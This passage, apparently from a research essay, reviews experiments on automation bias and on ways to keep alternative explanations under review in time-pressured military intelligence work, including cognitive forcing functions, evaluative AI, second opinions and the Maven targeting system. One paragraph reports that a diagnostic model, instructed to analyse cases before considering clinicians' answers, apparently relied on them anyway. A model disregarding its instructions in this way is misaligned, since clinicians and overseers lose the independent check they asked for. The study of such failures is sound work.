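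AI could also help before a crisis, when there is more time to think. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's most important effect will be to help people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. A planning staff could spend weeks asking several models what might cause a false warning, then have engineers test the suggestions. Officers on duty would then have a list of possible faults that they would not have time to draw up between an alarm and a decision.

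## Tests of ways to keep more explanations under review

Most experiments on remedies for automation bias gave members of the public small puzzles with no deadline, then counted how often they followed wrong advice. Two experiments varied how much time people had and whether they thought for themselves before or after seeing the machine's answer.

### Writing explanations down first

An analyst who has already written down "exercise" and "garrison relief" can add a machine's "preparation for attack" to the list, while one who sees the machine's label first has to come up with alternatives with that label already in mind. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people read an anchoring number either before or after the background to an estimate. On average, the estimates of those who read the number first were 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value, compared with 68% for those who read it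 afterwards.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested the order of work against the clock. They had 316 people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. Some saw an AI recommendation with an explanation at the start, and others saw it only after giving a first answer:

| | AI first | AI after a first answer |
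|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, no time pressure | 41% | 36% |
| Followed wrong advice, time pressure | 59% | 44% |
| Correct answers, time pressure | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle, time pressure | 41 | 55 |

Pressure made people much more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI's answer came first. Answering before seeing the AI's answer reduced this but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and the difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. In 20 minutes, someone working at these rates would get about 22 puzzles right with the AI first and 17 with the AI second. Seeing the AI's answer first may therefore suit an analyst who has to sort hundreds of routine alerts. An extra 14 seconds is a short delay when assessing a single warning that could start a battle.

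In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who had worked under time pressure kept their hurried habits after the pressure ended. An analyst coming off a crisis shift might do the same, which is a reason for the software to enforce the order of work.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, came closer to measuring the range of ideas people consider. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to settle a case of water pollution. Participants read seven documents and wrote an essay defending their decision, in either 10 or 30 minutes. The researchers varied when a chatbot was available and counted the valid arguments in each essay:

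| Chatbot available | Arguments in 10 minutes | Arguments in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.72 | 4.56 |
| Throughout | 3.26 | 4.42 |
| Last third of the time | 2.58 | 5.25 |
| Never | 3.03 | 5.12 |

With 10 minutes, people did best if they had the chatbot at the start, and many who got it only at the end had no time to use it well. With 30 minutes, those who got it only at the end did better than those who had it at the start. Each difference between the 30-minute groups was small enough to be chance, but the reversal in overall essay scores between the two time limits was statistically clear.

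People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes saw an average of 6.73 valid arguments in its replies but wrote only 4.42. Compared with the 10-minute group, they added almost no arguments beyond those it gave them, while people without a chatbot added about two. Late access also made essays more balanced. The gap between arguments for and against the offer averaged 3.42, compared with 4.41 for people who never had the chatbot. Eight people who had first argued only against the offer added about two arguments for it after using the chatbot.

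These were arguments about one decision, so the experiment doesn't show that analysts would think of more explanations for a convoy. But it is the best evidence that the right order of work depends on the time available.

Whether the AI gave its opinion first or second made less difference among doctors. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases, with no pressure to finish them all. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave a second opinion, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%. Both orders took between ten and twelve minutes a case.

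In the second-opinion group, clinicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The researchers instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on them anyway. An analyst who writes a list first should therefore leave it out of the prompt. Swaroop and colleagues also warn that experts who have put effort into their own answer may pay too little attention to good advice.

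### Forcing a pause

Designers can also add steps that make people stop before they accept a machine's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these steps, called "cognitive forcing functions," to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, diagnostic time-outs, and a requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

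*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. One design hid the AI's suggestion behind a button, another asked for an answer first, and the third made people wait 30 seconds. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions:

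| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The pauses helped people catch more of the AI's errors, but they still caught far fewer than people who had never seen its suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people who had to pause were correct about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. They seem to have rejected some good advice.

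The experiment had no time pressure and found no clear difference between the three designs. A 30-second wait is a short delay for one important warning, but it would add 100 minutes to a shift with 200 alerts. The experiment also didn't test the medical rule about naming an alternative, which would do most to keep another explanation under review. During a 30-second wait, an analyst can look at "preparation for attack" without considering any other explanation.

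### Explaining the machine's answer

An explanation could help people spot bad advice by exposing weak reasoning. But it usually supports only the answer the AI chose, so it can also give people more reasons to accept a mistake. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring. When the AI showed a wrong label with no explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. In every format, including those that added written reasons or highlighted the relevant text, people who saw wrong suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none.

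Explanations also take time to read. In an experiment reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants guessing people's incomes took an average of 41 seconds per person with a bare recommendation and 57 seconds when it came with evidence. They were not detectably more accurate with the evidence. A hurried analyst would probably do better to use those 16 seconds to look at the original photograph.

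### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI". The user chooses an explanation to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it. The system can also suggest new explanations or help to rule out unlikely ones, but it need not recommend anything. Of all the remedies, this one most directly addresses which explanations the user considers.

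Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that scores each item of evidence by its "weight":

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the explanation is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

Suppose soldiers preparing an attack would leave their ammunition behind one time in ten, and soldiers doing anything else would do so four times in ten. The ratio of these rates is 0.25, so the weight is negative and the abandoned ammunition counts against an attack. The system adds the weights of all the items, so it can count repeated evidence twice, as ACH can.

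In their main experiment, 302 people judged whether houses had low, medium or high prices. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them:

| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 24% |
| Minutes for 12 houses | 17.9 | 18.1 |

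Removing the recommendation greatly reduced reliance on wrong predictions and took no extra time, but it also led people to reject more correct predictions. The evidence-only system would produce more correct answers only when the model was right less than about 76% of the time, assuming that these rates stayed the same whatever the model's accuracy and that everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price. To use the evidence-only system with a more accurate model, an agency would have to value avoiding the model's errors more than the total number of correct answers.

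The system also failed when its evidence was misleading. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and every participant chose "medium", although the price was high. An enemy who plants evidence of a military exercise could fool an analyst in the same way, even if the screen lists "attack" as a possibility.

In a later, less encouraging test, Kornowicz had 375 people estimate whether individuals earned more than the median income. One group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against, but only 63% opened it for every person they judged. The group took about ten seconds longer per person than people without AI and was no more accurate. When describing how they had decided, people in all the AI groups mentioned an average of 1.6 to 2.0 of the individuals' characteristics, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. They may have considered more than they wrote down,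 but the result suggests that even a system that makes no recommendation can narrow the evidence people use.

The two tests may have had different results because their screens worked differently. Le and colleagues showed participants evidence for all the options, while Kornowicz's system responded only when someone clicked a button. Neither test used experts or a deadline, and a hurried analyst is presumably even less likely to press an optional button.

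### Opposing arguments and second opinions

An agency could instead tell an AI to argue against whatever the analyst believes. MITRE's *Intelligence After Next* proposes tools that search for reports contradicting an analyst's hypothesis as well as reports supporting it, but it describes no trial of these tools. The closest experimental evidence comes from the number game by Batista and Griffiths, in which a chatbot that contradicted people's theories helped them much less than one that chose examples at random.

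A model told to argue against "attack" will produce an argument whether or not an attack is coming, so the existence of the argument is not evidence. A report the model finds may be evidence if the analyst had overlooked it and can open it. Asking for "the three reports that fit an attack least well" is safer than asking for a persuasive case, and the answer is quicker to check.

Second opinions have better support, provided people form them separately. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used more than 41,000 earlier decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. This procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points.

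The gain came from cases where the AI was right. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person independently chose the AI's answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person chose its answer slightly more than half the time, which suggests that people often get the same cases wrong as machines do.

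The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and nobody tested it under time pressure. It is also designed to settle on an answer. If an analyst and a classifier both mistake a decoy for a missile launcher, the inquiry ends because they agree, and no one suggests a decoy. An agency that wanted to keep more explanations under review would have to compare the lists of explanations that the analyst and the classifier considered, as well as their verdicts.

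Using several AI models is cheaper than finding another analyst, but models that learned from similar data may share blind spots. If three models each miss the correct explanation 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases. If half of each model's misses come from a blind spot shared by all three, they will all miss it in about 10% of cases. The analyst couldn't tell from the models' agreement alone whether their errors were independent.

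### Labels, training and accountability

Labels that show which claims a machine produced, and from which sources, help readers see which claims to question. They would have warned readers of the false report about the Chinese ship. If software adds the labels automatically, they take almost none of the analyst's time. But none of the experiments on AI advice compared intelligence reports with and without them, so their effect on a hurried reader is unknown. The labels also need to be specific, because readers would soon stop noticing "AI-assisted" if it appeared on every report. A label such as "AI identified the cargo from the manifest; no analyst has checked" would help a commander decide what to ask.

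A report that presents a chatbot's reading of a manifest as ordinary intelligence already seems hard to reconcile with the rules on sources in ICD 203, the US directive on analytic standards, even if those rules were not written with chatbots in mind.

International texts put more emphasis on training. Kahn and colleagues quote a political declaration on military AI that calls for training that will "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. A United Nations negotiating text from May 2025 also calls for measures to detect and correct the bias. Neither passage specifies a method. General instruction may not be enough. The trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, and the West Point cadets' better results may have other causes.

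Training might work better if it identified who needs help. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people's behavior in the first half predicted who would rely too much on the AI in the second half. Under pressure, those who relied on it most got 55% of hard puzzles right when the AI's answer came first and 70% when it came second. The others did about as well in either order and were faster when the AI's answer came first. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, an agency could plant wrong AI answers in exercises to see who relies on them, then set each analyst's software accordingly.

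Holding analysts accountable could help or harm. In Kruglanski's theory, people who expect to justify their reasoning feel less need to settle on an answer. But an analyst who expects punishment for a bad outcome may find it safest to follow the machine, because others will then blame the software. Asking "Which explanations did you reject, and why?" after correct reports as well as wrong ones would avoid rewarding that strategy. Answering takes a minute or two if analysts keep notes, and much longer if they must reconstruct their reasoning.

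### Using AI to check AI after Minab

US Central Command responded to the Minab school strike partly by adding more AI. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more public information and tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets.

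Whether this reduces dependence on AI depends on where the checking software gets its evidence. Defense One (2026) reports a preliminary Pentagon finding that the school building once belonged to the neighbouring base but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Software that compared the database entry with recent satellite images or public maps would have a good chance of detecting the change, while software that only reread the entry would repeat the mistake. Maven still can't correct outdated information in the military's official databases, so the same error could recur the next time someone uses the entry.

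People may also check less once they know that software is checking. Suppose a list of targets contains ten mistakes, and human reviewers working alone catch half of them:

| AI check | What reviewers then do | Mistakes left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Catch half | 5 |
| Catches 6, using new evidence | Still catch half of the rest | 2 |
| Catches 6, using new evidence | Relax, and catch one in ten of the rest | 3.6 |
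| Catches 2, using the same old records | Relax, and catch one in ten of the rest | 7.2 |

An AI check can be worth having even if it makes people careless, but if the check is poor, it can leave more mistakes than having none. The greatest danger is that reviewers treat the absence of a flag as clearance and miss problems the check failed to flag, which are errors of omission. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists target management, computer-vision detections and generative AI among the system's capabilities. Planners may therefore see a target and the check on it in the same software, and have trouble telling whether both rely on the same data.

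The military could measure this by planting known mistakes in practice target lists and recording who catches them, with and without the AI check, but it has published no such test. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed but that people may have been unable to keep up with the pace. If commanders use the time automated checks save to approve more targets, reviewers will have no more time for each one than before.

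### A thirty-minute warning

At 02:00 a decision-support system reports that six mobile missile launchers have left a coastal base. A commander with two warships nearby wants an assessment by 02:30, and two analysts are on shift. The system has also produced an explanation, "preparing to fire on shipping". If it displays that explanation with the alert, the analysts will not be able to list possible explanations independently. The software should show only the movement until they have made their lists.

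| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00–02:04 | Each analyst separately writes down possible explanations |
| 02:04–02:16 | They compare lists and look for reports that would distinguish the explanations |
| 02:16–02:20 | They open the system's explanation and a language model's list |
| 02:20–02:26 | They check the original reports for any explanation they had missed |
| 02:26–02:30 | They write the assessment, including what AI contributed |

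The language model starts generating its list at 02:00, so the analysts lose no time by waiting until 02:16 to read it. It receives the raw reports but not the analysts' opinions, and is asked for several explanations with the evidence against each.

One analyst writes "attack" and "exercise", and the other writes "attack" and "maintenance". The reports show that the launchers have scattered to six wooded sites and that their targeting radar is off. The analysts think they would see this two times in ten before an attack, and one time in ten during either an exercise or maintenance. If the three explanations were equally likely at first, the probability of an attack is now 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 50%.

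At 02:16 the model's list adds a fourth explanation, that the army is hiding the launchers because it fears an attack on its base. If that were true, the analysts would expect to see scattered launchers with their radar off eight times in ten. If all four explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability of an attack by the army falls to 2 in 12, or about 17%, and hiding becomes the most likely explanation at about 67%. The commander's best move may also change, since bringing the warships closer could frighten the army into firing.

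Several remedies fit into the half hour because they take only minutes or happen in the background. A full ACH matrix for dozens of reports would not fit, nor would a long debate with a model. If the analysts still disagreed at 02:26, waking a colleague for a third opinion would make them miss the deadline, so they should report the disagreement instead. Training and software tests have to happen before the night shift starts.

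When analysts have only ten minutes, the results from Zhi and colleagues favour opening the model's list at once. The analysts could still spend the first minute writing down their own explanations, then use the remaining time to check whichever explanation would most change the commander's decision. Even thirty minutes could be too short for the slower routine. Zhi and colleagues' participants had seven documents to read, and an analyst with sixty documents might feel as hurried with thirty minutes as they did with ten.
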